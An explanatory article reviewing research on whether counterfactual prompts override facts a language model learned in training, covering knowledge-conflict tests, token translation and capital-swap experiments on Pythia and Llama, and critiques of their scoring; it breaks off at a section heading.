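# Can a prompt override what a language model learned in training? Evidence from token translation and counterfactual prompts

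## What does it mean for a prompt to override what a model has learned?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. The user supplies a passage, called the prompt, and the model produces the words that follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Two things shape every continuation: what the model picked up in training and what stands in the prompt. Most of the time they agree, and an observer cannot tell which of them produced the answer. To separate them, researchers write prompts in which they disagree. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, introduced one that later studies have reused:

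> The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:

A model trained on ordinary text learns to link Poland to Warsaw, but the first sentence of the prompt links it to London. Yu and colleagues call Warsaw the memorized answer and London the in-context answer. The prompt has overridden the stored fact if the model answers "London" when it would otherwise have answered "Warsaw".

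### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a longer passage, it picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability the model gives each token in a very large body of text, based on the tokens before it (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the network uses to compute its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

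The training text contains many sentences about Poland, and a network predicts them better if its weights lead from "the capital of Poland is" to "Warsaw". The model learns this association from the text, without anyone entering it into a database. Such facts and associations are the model's parametric knowledge, which Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines as knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights.

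That definition is hard to apply directly, because no one can read a list of facts off 175 billion numbers. Experimenters therefore look at the model's behaviour instead. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's parametric knowledge on a question as its response when the prompt contains only that question. The response need not be true. If a model always answers "Krakow" when asked for the capital of Poland, Krakow is its parametric answer.

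A model can also learn from its prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that GPT-3 could carry out many tasks from a short instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. They called this in-context learning. Its effects last only while the text stays in the prompt. Without the sentence about London, the model behaves exactly as it did before. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that the term should cover any case in which earlier text improves later predictions. A model that picks up "London" from one sentence and repeats it after the question would be about the simplest example.

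A base model has only been trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on human judgments of its output, to produce a post-trained model. Xiao and Zhu note that the instruction step may need only tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, while the original training uses billions or trillions of tokens. Given the Poland prompt, a base model continues a document that opens with a false sentence and then asks about it. Such a document could be a reading exercise, a trick question or a badly edited quiz. A post-trained model has been trained to treat the same text as a request from someone who wants a useful reply.

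### Instructions, demonstrations and claims

A prompt can push a model towards an answer in different ways, which studies of "context" do not always distinguish. The most direct is an explicit instruction, such as "Answer from the document below." Another is a set of demonstrations, examples of inputs and outputs from which the model must infer the task. The prompt "Q: Japan A: Tokyo Q: Chile A: Santiago Q: Poland A:" never mentions capitals, but the examples imply that the answer should be one. The third is a stated claim, as in the prompt that gives London as the capital of Poland. That prompt contains a false sentence and a question, but doesn't say whether to use the sentence to answer the question. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task ambiguous. London is correct if the task is reading comprehension, and Warsaw is correct if it is geography.

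*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) kept the false claim fixed and varied the instruction, which showed how much the answer depends on telling the model which source to use. The experiment put 100 factual questions to five post-trained models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and accompanied each question with a sentence giving a wrong answer. All five models gave the wrong answer essentially every time when told to use only the document. They still gave it in 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek V3) of cases when told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. A figure for how often models "follow the context" therefore means little unless the instruction is reported too.

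Demonstrations and instructions also seem to work through partly separate mechanisms. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models the same tasks in both forms, including naming a country's capital. For each form, they identified the 20 attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one, that contributed most. Only seven heads appeared on both lists in the 3-billion-parameter models, and only four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. They also concluded that base models can already learn from demonstrations, whereas following instructions depends on post-training, though Lampinen and colleagues observe that base models respond to instructions to some extent. Demonstrations may therefore override what a model has learned in cases where instructions do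 not, or the reverse.

### When is there anything to override?

A prompt may supply new information rather than contradict what the weights already hold. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definition of a made-up word and asked for a sentence that used it, which it could often produce. The model had no stored meaning for the prompt to override. Similarly, a model that is given the sentence "The capital of Velmora is London", where Velmora is an invented country, and goes on to answer "London" has used the prompt without overriding anything it learned in training.

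A prompt may also call up something the model learned in training. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then leaves "goodbye" for the model to complete. The examples show that the task is translation into French, but the French for "goodbye" isn't in the prompt and has to come from the model's weights. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model in this position learns a task on the spot or recognizes one it met in training. Either way, the answer depends on both the prompt and stored knowledge, and the prompt doesn't override that knowledge. A prompt that repeats a stored fact ("The capital of Poland is Warsaw") doesn't test overriding either, because "Warsaw" could have come from the prompt or the weights.

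A prompt and a model's training support different answers only when the prompt contradicts something the model has stored. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) named this situation a knowledge conflict and introduced a standard way to create one, which is to replace the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. In the paper's example, the altered passage has the United States declaring war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the model still answers "Germany". Augenstein distinguishes this conflict between context and memory from a conflict within memory, which arises when the training text contained contradictory versions of a fact. The second kind can leave a model without a firm answer for the prompt to override.

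The form of the prompt and its relation to stored knowledge vary independently, as these examples show.

| | Supplies something new | Calls up something stored | Contradicts something stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "If asked for the capital of Velmora, answer London." | "Name the capital of Poland." | "If asked for the capital of Poland, answer London." |
| Demonstrations | Velmora -> Tisk, Ardune -> Pell, Velmora -> | Japan -> Tokyo, Chile -> Santiago, Poland -> | France -> Rome, Italy -> Paris, Britain -> Warsaw, Poland -> |
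| Claim | "The capital of Velmora is London." | "The capital of Poland is Warsaw." | "The capital of Poland is London." |

Override is possible only in the right-hand column. Success in the other two can be impressive, but it is evidence of something else.

### Scoring the answer

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capital experiment on 31 open models and defined its two basic quantities:

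- P(memorized) = P(Warsaw | prompt), the probability of the memorized answer given the whole prompt;
- P(in-context) = P(London | prompt), the probability of the answer that the prompt supplies.

For a large set of prompts, the same symbols stand for the share on which the model gives each kind of answer. The researchers paired 218 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 47,299 prompts like the Poland one.

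There are two common ways to decide which answer a model has given. One is to let it write. Under greedy decoding the model takes the single most probable token at each step, so the result involves no chance. Fouilhé and colleagues let each model produce up to ten tokens and then searched the text for "Warsaw", "London" or an accepted variant. The other method generates nothing. It places each candidate after "A:" and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them. When a name takes several tokens, its log-probability is a sum:

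log P(answer | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

Suppose a model splits "Warsaw" into two tokens, "War" and "saw", and gives "War" a probability of 0.3 and "saw" a probability of 0.9 after "War". The whole name then has a probability of 0.27. The natural logarithm of 0.27, about −1.31, is the sum of the logarithms of the two tokens' probabilities.

Log-probability comparison and greedy decoding can give different answers. If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.40 after "A:", "London" 0.25 and "Warsaw" 0.20, the log-probability comparison returns London, since −1.39 is greater than −1.61. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and may go on to "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", or to Krakow, or it may reach its ten-token limit before naming a city. In Fouilhé and colleagues' data, the two methods agreed closely on how often models gave the memorized answer, with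 a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation was only about 0.73 for the in-context answer, mainly because greedy decoding sometimes produced a third answer, which a comparison between two candidates cannot return.

Greedy decoding is closer to what a user would see, but a reply such as "not London but Warsaw" is hard to score with a simple text search because it contains both names. The log-probability comparison shows which of the two candidates is more probable under the model, even when the model would have written neither.

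The memorization ratio, an older measure from Longpre and colleagues, divides the number of memorized answers by the number of memorized and substituted answers combined, so it excludes answers that are neither. If 100 prompts yield 30 memorized answers like Warsaw, 50 substituted answers like London and 20 that are neither, the ratio is 30/80, or 0.375, while P(memorized) is 30/100, or 0.30.

### Why the test needs a baseline

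Suppose two models both answer "London" to the Poland prompt. Without the false sentence, the first answers "Warsaw" and the second gives no sensible answer. Both get the same score on the test, but the prompt overrode a stored answer only in the first model. The second had no stored answer and repeated the only city in the prompt. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about the memorization ratio, noting that the lowest scores may include questions to which the model never had the original answer.

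Asking the question first without a conflicting prompt shows whether a model has learned the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues did this and found that the reason for low memorization differed by topic. When asked who wrote a given book, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time, so their near-total failure to give the memorized author in the conflict test is not evidence that they deferred to the prompt. For capitals and official languages, models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of the facts, so the prompt did conflict with what they had learned.

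However, a model may still have learned a fact that it fails to recall. When the same researchers compared the log-probabilities that the models gave to the true answer and a random wrong one, the models favored the true answer at least 50% of the time for every model and topic. Guessing would also score 50%, so results near 50% prove little, but those well above it suggest that the weights hold a trace of the fact too weak to appear in free writing.

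Studies differ in how well their baselines establish what a model had learned. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the substitution, but that prompt included the unaltered passage, so the model could have read the answer there. Bae and colleagues asked the question alone and built the contradiction from the model's reply, which guarantees that the two answers differ. Jeripity Venkata also asked each question alone, and the models' accuracy ranged from 62% for GPT-5.5 to 40% for DeepSeek V3. The rates at which these models adopted the document's answer include questions they had answered incorrectly, so the rates don't measure only overrides of correct knowledge. Some of the wrong answers may have been stable false associations, which a prompt can also override. Others were probably guesses, and asking once does not distinguish the two.

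For the running example, the cleanest test is to give the model "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" with and without the sentence about London, changing nothing else. If the model answers Warsaw without the sentence and London with it, the prompt has overridden what the model learned.

### Override, erasure and belief

An override in this sense changes the model's output but not its weights, so it does not erase the learned answer, Warsaw. Yu and colleagues could shift a model's answers from one city to the other by rescaling a single attention head, which suggests that both answers remain available inside the network.

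A prompt can override what a model has learned without the model coming to believe the prompt, if belief requires more than repeating a sentence when asked. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three signs of a deeply held belief: the model uses the fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and shows internal activity similar to that produced by true statements. For example, a model told that cakes bake at 450°F would be expected to use that figure when writing code for a smart oven. The researchers tried to instil false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts for each fact. The prompted model did use the false facts in related tasks, but it often dropped them when another model argued against them, and its internal activity differed from that produced by true statements.

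Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found much the same in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Before any special training, the model almost always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a false fact there. They also used a technique that translates a network's internal activity into the words it points towards. As the model processed text that treated the false fact as true, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. So a model can answer "London" while something in its internal activity still marks the claim as untrue.

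## What are the token translation and capital-swap tests, and what did they find?

Researchers disagree about what a model does when it learns a task from examples in its prompt. It may answer from memory, without working out any rule, because its training text is so large that it may contain the test question or text much like it. Or training may have given it a general procedure that works on whatever the prompt contains, as a program for copying text works on any text. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built six tests to find out which account is right. Only two of them, token translation and the capital swap, involve stored knowledge.

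There was evidence for both accounts. In 2024, Golchin and colleagues found that when examples in the prompt raised a model's scores, the scores correlated strongly with memorization of the test material. Olsson and colleagues had reported in 2022 that a model that has seen A followed by B will produce B after the next A, "regardless of what A and B are". Niu and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the choice of tasks. Golchin's group used standard language benchmarks, which may have leaked into the training text, while Olsson's group studied pattern repetition, a much narrower skill. The six tests fall between these two kinds of task.

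### The six tests

Four of the tests use sequences of random tokens that almost certainly never appeared in the training text, so a model has nothing to recall. The other two require words or facts learned in training. Niu and colleagues assumed that these would be harder, because the model has to combine stored knowledge with the prompt's pattern or ignore that knowledge.

| Test | Template | Example | Right answer |
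|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | P T R P → T | mark 40 crane node total Yolk yes mark 40 crane node | total |
| Copying with gaps | P U X T R P V X → T | mark 40 Garlic right node total Yolk yes mark 40 Tim Content node | total |
| Word index | S₁ … Sₙ -> Sᵢ | mark 40 crane -> 40; Yolk yes node -> yes; total right Garlic -> | right |
| Word content | … Tᵢ … -> Lᵢ | mark 40 crane -> gluten; total yes node -> river; Yolk mark Garlic -> | gluten |
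| Token translation | English word -> German word | cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog -> | Hund |
| Capital swap | A and B swap capitals; A now has B's; B now has → A's | If we switch the capitals of Poland and Britain, then Poland's capital is London and Britain's capital is | Warsaw |

In the two copying templates, P, R, U and V are runs of random tokens, while T and X are single tokens. In literal copying, the model is given P, then T, then some filler, then P again, and should produce T. Copying with gaps inserts filler into the pattern and uses different filler the second time, so the two stretches no longer match token for token. The token just before the answer is still X in both places, so a model could find the answer by looking up what followed X earlier, though the matching context around X is more broken up.

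Word index and word content both use demonstrations, given as pairs from which the model has to infer the rule. In the word index example, the answer is always the second word. In word content, the label depends on which marker word the sequence contains, regardless of the marker's position. For example, "mark" goes with "gluten" and "yes" with "river". Niu and colleagues regard word content as a simplified form of tasks such as sentiment classification, in which words of praise or complaint determine the label. They made the test harder by adding marker words, labels and distractors, which are extra tokens that don't affect the label.

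In the token translation test, the prompt gives some English words with their translations, then a new English word for the model to translate. As in the French example from Lampinen and colleagues, the model gets the task from the prompt and the word from its weights, so a right answer shows that it can use both together. The test dates back to GPT-3. According to Niu and colleagues, Brown and colleagues listed translation among the three in-context abilities that took that model the most training to develop.

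In the capital swap, the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. To complete the Poland and Britain example, a model has to retrieve Warsaw, which its training links to Poland, and give it as the capital of Britain, which its training links to London. In the prompt from Yu and colleagues, where Poland's capital is London, a model can answer "London" by repeating a word it has just read. In the capital swap, London is the only city in the prompt, and repeating it gives the wrong answer. Niu and colleagues therefore treat "Warsaw" as a sign that the prompt has overridden the stored fact, although a model could reach the right answer in other ways.

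### Materials, models and scoring

For the translation test, the researchers asked ChatGPT for 500 simple nouns that a beginner would know, in English and one other language at a time. They cut the list by hand to 200 words, such as "apple" and "palace", preferring those that form a single token. The paper's description of the test lists German, Spanish and Italian as the other languages, and its appendix also has a French list. A few words, such as "radio" and "internet", are spelled alike in all of these languages. For the random-token tests, the researchers mostly sampled whole words from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English.

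Each test had 1,000 items. An answer counted as correct only if the target token was the model's most probable next token, which is equivalent to one step of greedy decoding. For example, if the target was Warsaw, a model that gave Warsaw a probability of 30% and London 31% would fail the item.

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of base models that Biderman and colleagues released in 2023 for this kind of research. Niu and colleagues used ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers also saved copies of each model, known as checkpoints, during training, so researchers can give the same test to every checkpoint and watch an ability develop. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), each model has 154 checkpoints: 11 from step 0 to step 512, at doubling intervals, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step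 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after roughly 2 billion tokens and the last step after 300 billion.

The study also included four finished Llama models from Meta. Three were base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the fourth was the post-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter model.

### What models can do with random tokens

The table gives the percentage of right answers for some of the models and settings.

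| Test and setting | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ten-token pattern | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Copying, gap of 5 | 17.9 | 64.9 | 86.5 | 84.4 | 97.3 |
| Copying, gap of 10 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Word index, last of four | 16.2 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Word index, second of four | 2.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
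| Word content, no distractors | 55.2 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Word content, 10 distractors | 37.1 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 66.9 | 71.8 |

Pythia models with 70 million parameters or fewer almost never copied correctly. Models with 410 million or more copied almost perfectly when the repeated pattern was at least five tokens long. Since no training text could have contained these sequences, the models must have picked up the repetition from the prompt. This is strong evidence against the view that in-context learning is only recall. It doesn't show how much recall contributes to ordinary benchmark scores, and Niu and colleagues accept that many results credited to in-context learning probably reflect memorization.

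The near-perfect scores depend on the length of the repeated pattern. When only one token repeated, Pythia 12B was right between 62% and 83% of the time, depending on how much filler separated the repeats. One repeated token is weak evidence that the text after it will repeat too. With a one-token pattern and 20 tokens of filler, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B copied correctly 89.9% of the time and the post-trained version only 30.9%. The two versions scored almost the same when the pattern was five tokens or longer.

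Gaps reduced accuracy even in large models. Pythia 12B's accuracy fell from 99.9% with no gap to 70.7% with a gap of ten tokens. Accuracy also did not rise steadily with size. Pythia 2.8B beat both the 6.9B and 12B models with the ten-token gap.

On word index, accuracy depended heavily on the word's position. Pythia 12B found the last of four words 90.1% of the time and the first 77.8%, but the second only 22.4% and the third 29.7%. Picking one of the four at random would score 25%. The model seems to have picked up from the examples that the answer was a word in the list, but not which of the middle positions to use. The pattern was the same with 20 words, where it scored 90.3% on the last word, 14.6% on the first and about 4% on the tenth, compared with 5% for guessing.

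Distractors had a similar effect on word content. With two marker words and two labels, Pythia 12B's accuracy fell from 99.4% with no distractors to 82.3% with five and 66.9% with ten. Random guessing would give 50%. The rule to learn stayed the same, and only the amount of irrelevant material changed.

### Rare tokens are harder to copy

A program that copies whatever followed a repeated string would handle rare tokens as well as common ones. To test whether the models do too, Niu and colleagues needed to know how often each token occurred in training. Counting tokens in a training set this large takes a lot of computation, so they used the tokenizer's numbering as an estimate. Tokenizers of the type used by Pythia and Llama start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most common sequences into new tokens, numbering them in order, so tokens with lower numbers are usually more common.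 The match is imperfect, partly because developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model.

The researchers divided Pythia's tokens into ranges of 1,000 and repeated the literal copying test within each range, using patterns of ten tokens. Accuracy fell as token numbers rose, with a correlation of about −0.70 for the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models and −0.76 for the largest. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfectly straight-line decline, and 0 would mean no linear relation. For the Llama models, the correlations were between −0.63 and −0.94 over the first 100,000 tokens. Their accuracy then dropped sharply exactly where the tokenizer's 28,000 additional, mostly rare, non-English tokens begin.

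These correlations show how closely accuracy follows token rarity, but give little indication of how far accuracy falls. Rarity may not fully explain the differences in accuracy. The larger Pythia models scored 98.6% to 99.9% on whole English words, higher than on any numbered range, even those with the most common tokens. The numbered ranges also contain word fragments, which may make them harder to copy for reasons other than frequency.

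The effect weakened early in training and then levelled off. Copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000 (about 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens), first with common tokens. The correlation was around −0.95 at that stage, weakened to about −0.7 by step 20,000, and stayed there until the end of training. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tokens followed the same pattern and was about the same size in every Pythia model that could do the test. The difference in accuracy between easy and hard versions of the other tests also persisted. For example, accuracy at different gap lengths rose and fell at the same checkpoints, and the difference between the curves became roughly constant. A cointegration test, which checks whether two series keep a stable relationship over time, supported this interpretation.

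Niu and colleagues conclude that these limits are inherent to in-context learning and that neither more training nor larger models would remove them. The Llama results only partly support this claim. A ten-token gap lowered Pythia 12B's score by 29 percentage points, but lowered the score of the smaller, newer Llama 3.1 8B by only six. In a version of word content with five marker words, four labels and ten distractors, the Llama model scored 90.4% and Pythia 12B scored 61.3%. But the simpler version with ten distractors remained hard for both, and the correlation with rarity appeared in every Llama model. The largest model in the study has less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, so whether the effect persists in much larger models is an open question.

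A network could carry out the right algorithm and still make mistakes on rare tokens because training gave it poor representations of them. Two other papers found something like symbolic procedures inside models. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads that continue a pattern over abstract variables, and others that then fetch the token a variable stands for. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel) traced a similar circuit in three model families. The circuit was already working well before the models reached high accuracy, and the causal contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. The frequency effect rules out an algorithm that works equally well on all tokens, but it is compatible with a rougher one of this kind.

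### Token translation improves gradually

Literal copying improved suddenly between steps 512 and 1,000 in the Pythia models, while token translation showed no such jump. Translation accuracy kept rising well into the later part of training, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Niu and colleagues report the translation and capital-swap results as curves, without a table of scores, so their findings are more about how the two abilities develop than about how accurate the models become.

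The late, slow rise would be expected if translation requires both following the pattern "English word, arrow, German word" and knowing that "dog" is "Hund", and models learn these at different times. The copying test roughly measures the first ability, and models of 410 million parameters or more could do it by around step 2,000 to 4,000. Models have to learn the vocabulary gradually from whatever German, Spanish and Italian the training text contains. The study did not test vocabulary separately, so it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from learning words and how much from getting better at combining them with the pattern.

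The researchers took the best score that each size of model reached at any checkpoint and fitted a scaling law, a formula relating performance to the number of parameters, N:

Performance ∼ −2.77 × 10⁻⁷ × N^0.6675

This cannot be a complete formula for accuracy, because the minus sign would make larger models worse, when in fact they did better. Without the minus sign, the formula gives a plausible accuracy of 28% for a model with 1 billion parameters but an impossible 148% for one with 12 billion. A constant may be missing, or the minus sign may be an error and the formula may fit the largest models poorly. The best reading is that translation improved smoothly with model size.

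Niu and colleagues go further and call the improvement predictable. But they fitted the curve to models they had already tested, which is easier than forecasting. A stronger test would be to fit the curve to the smaller models alone and predict the score of the 12-billion-parameter model, but the paper doesn't report one. Using the best checkpoint for each size also makes the trend look smoother, because it leaves out any later decline in the score.

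### The capital swap comes late and fluctuates

The capital-swap ability also appeared much later in training than copying did, and it developed far less regularly than translation. The published curve fluctuates heavily even though each point is an average over five neighbouring checkpoints, which late in training span about 10 billion tokens of text. The researchers did not fit a scaling law to it.

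They attribute the irregularity to the difficulty of the task. The model has to work out what the swap implies, retrieve a capital that the prompt doesn't mention, and then produce a sentence that its training to predict ordinary text makes especially unlikely, such as "Britain's capital is Warsaw." A failure at any of these steps gives a wrong answer.

The scoring may add to the fluctuation. If Warsaw and London have nearly equal probabilities on many items, a small change in the weights can turn many right answers into wrong ones. Niu and colleagues were aware of this problem and also measured copying by log-probability, which registers gradual changes. The jump between steps 512 and 1,000 still appeared in that measurement, after a period of decline. They reported no log-probabilities for the capital swap. Such measurements would show whether the relative probabilities of the two cities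 really move back and forth during training or stay nearly equal for a long time.

Either way, these models give the swapped answer less reliably than they translate. A model may get an item right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next on the same prompt. A single test of a finished Pythia model would therefore be a poor guide to how well similar models let a prompt override a stored fact, because the result depends partly on when training stopped. The published curves for both tests cover only Pythia, so they don't show whether the Llama models, which did better on most of the random-token tests, are also steadier on the capital-swap test.

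### A common pattern inside the network

Niu and colleagues also looked for something inside Pythia 12B that all six tests share. As a transformer processes a prompt, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for every token. In Pythia 12B, each list has 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers used singular value decomposition to split this matrix into 5,120 independent directions. They then measured how strongly each direction alone supported the right answer, averaging over 1,000 items per test at each checkpoint.

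In all six tests, the score of the strongest single direction peaked at around step 1,000 and then declined, while the number of directions scoring above 0.2 rose until around step 20,000 and then fell slowly to a stable level above zero. So the model at first spreads the answer over more and more directions and later relies on fewer of them.

The timing matches the copying results, where the difference between common and rare tokens was greatest at step 1,000 and the correlation with rarity settled at step 20,000. Niu and colleagues suggest that the use of directions and the ability to generalize are connected. This is still a hypothesis based on curves of similar shape, because they did not alter any direction to see whether performance changed. The two statistics also do little to explain why the model favors Warsaw or London at a given checkpoint in the capital swap. The directions in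 that test followed the same smooth course as in the others, while its accuracy fluctuated.

### The conclusions and what supports them

On the original dispute, Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning remains built on token statistics, and is neither an illusion created by memorization nor a symbolic algorithm. They base this only on the four random-token tests. The models' ability to copy random tokens is evidence against memorization, while the effects of rarity, gaps, position and distractors are evidence against a strict algorithm. The researchers leave translation and the capital swap out of this argument because both need knowledge from the training text, and they could not rule out that the text contained similar items. Those two tests found that complex abilities develop late, but only translation provided evidence that they develop smoothly.

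The paper draws two inferences about AI safety. One responds to Olsson and colleagues' worry that a prompt can teach a model something new and possibly unwanted after training ends. Niu and colleagues reply that in-context learning stays tied to the statistics of the training text, and they conjecture that there is an upper limit on what a model can learn from a prompt alone. Their evidence is the copying test, where accuracy was almost perfect on common tokens and somewhat lower on rare ones. This shows a dependence on training, but it falls far short of showing a general limit. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning, but agrees that models rely on prior knowledge along with any examples they receive.

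Some safety researchers fear that harmful abilities, such as deceiving or manipulating users, could emerge late in training without anyone noticing. Niu and colleagues also say that their results challenge this fear, because in-context learning is detectable after 1,000 steps and then grows measurably. Translation fits that description. Copying fits it less well, because it went from almost nothing to a clear ability between two neighbouring checkpoints, and only finer checkpoints could show whether the change was really sudden. The capital swap fits worst, because it comes late and its accuracy at one checkpoint does little to predict its accuracy at the next. None of the six tests measures deception or any other harmful ability, so extending the results from tasks like translating nouns to harmful behaviour relies on analogy.

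## Does a right answer on these tests show that the prompt overrode the training?

A right answer on token translation doesn't show an override, because the prompt and the training favor the same word. A right answer on the capital swap shows one in a limited sense, if the model knew the real capitals. It doesn't show that the model worked out the exchange, since a simpler process would give the same answer on every item. These conclusions come from an analysis of the tests' wording and word lists, and Niu and colleagues do not draw them.

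### Translation has no rival answer

A model that completes "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->" with "Hund" gives the same word it would give if asked directly for the German for "dog". The prompt selects that stored association from others, such as "cat" or "bark", and does not contradict it.

The proper baseline for the translation prompt is "The German word for dog is". If the model completes that with "Hund" as well, the examples have changed the question but not the stored answer. Selection could be counted as a kind of override if the baseline were "dog ->" alone, since a model might continue that with "cat". However, "dog ->" alone doesn't specify a translation, so "cat" isn't the model's stored answer to the translation question.

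### Some right translations are copies

Translation scores have a further problem, which is that many of the words are the same in both languages. A model can get "radio" right in Spanish by repeating the input. The paper prints its 200-word lists, and a count of the matching pairs gives these figures:

| Language | Pairs with the same spelling | Share of the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 31 ignoring capitals, 0 otherwise | 15.5% or 0% | Hand, Radio, Wind |
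| French | 27 | 13.5% | table, radio, golf |
| Italian | 17 | 8.5% | banana, file, zoo |
| Spanish | 13 | 6.5% | chocolate, radio, bar |

A model that knew no French and copied every input would therefore score 13.5% on the French list. Three of the French words ("zero", "cinema" and "video") match only because the lists leave out accents. On the German list, copying alone would score zero if the scoring distinguishes "hand" from "Hand". The model would also have to capitalize each word, which the examples suggest because every German word in them starts with a capital.

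Words spelled almost the same in both languages could add to these totals. Niu and colleagues preferred words that form a single token, but a tokenizer might still split the Spanish "musica" into "music" and "a". If the scoring used only the first token, copying the English "music" would count as a right answer.

How much copying could inflate a score depends on the score. Let *s* be the share of words with the same spelling, and suppose that the model gets all of them right by copying. If *t* is its accuracy on the remaining words, its overall accuracy *A* is:

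A = s + (1 − s) × t

On the French list, an overall score of 40% would mean an accuracy of only about 31% on the words that need translating, while a score of 90% would mean about 88%. Copying distorts low scores much more than high ones, and low scores come from small models and early checkpoints. These differences are upper limits on the effect of copying, because a model may also know that "table" is a French word. Leaving out the matching pairs would easily remove this distortion.

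Models do copy when they should translate. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) followed single-word translation in a multilingual model during training and found that mistaken copying was the most common kind of error, peaking at 53.2% of all errors. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, the model wrote "irréparable" instead of "erroné", copying the opening "irr". It learned pairs with identical tokens first, then pairs that shared some tokens, then pairs that shared none. Copying gave a valid answer for only 4.4% of that study's test words, a smaller share than in any of the four lists above if capitalization is ignored. If Pythia learns in the same order, the early part of its translation curve may reflect copying more than knowledge of vocabulary.

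### Finding the task and carrying it out

Low translation scores are also ambiguous, because the model may not know the word or may not have inferred from the examples that it should translate. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, separated these two possibilities using training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took 100 English sentences from an existing benchmark, translated them into Spanish with Google Translate, and put two worked examples before each test sentence. The paper describes the task as English to Spanish, but its sample prompts go from Spanish to English.

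In one version, the labels "X:" and "Y:" marked the two languages, so the model had to infer from the examples that the task was translation. Early checkpoints did clearly worse on the first token of the translation than on the second. First-token accuracy then rose sharply at around step 50,000, while second-token accuracy improved more gradually. In the other version, the labels were "Spanish:" and "English:", and the difference between the two tokens disappeared. The early checkpoints could therefore begin a translation, but two examples with uninformative labels were not enough for them to identify the task. The second token is easier because the start of the translation already indicates what kind of text should follow.

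Each point on these curves is based on 100 sentences, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The experiment used whole sentences, while Niu and colleagues used single words, but it is still relevant to their test because OLMo-2 had trouble with the first token, and a one-token answer has only a first token. Pythia's slow improvement in translation could come partly from getting better at recognizing the task. Repeating the test with prompts such as "English: dog German:" would show how much of the improvement comes from that.

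Daniels and colleagues classify their translation task as task recognition, in which a model identifies a task from examples and solves it with knowledge from training. In task learning, by contrast, the model learns how to solve the task from the examples. Token translation is also task recognition, which is another reason not to count it as an override.

Before studying OLMo-2, the same researchers found a similar split in a small transformer they trained on sequences of numbers. Each prompt contained several labelled sequences, then repeated one label and continued that sequence. When the researchers replaced the repeated label with that of a different sequence, the fully trained model's first prediction followed the wrong label. Its later predictions were almost unaffected, because by then the numbers after the label identified the sequence. Since the label and the numbers pointed to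 different sequences, the researchers could tell which cue the model was using at each point. In the capital swap, several cues favor the same answer, so the score doesn't show which one the model used.

### What the answer "Ottawa" leaves open

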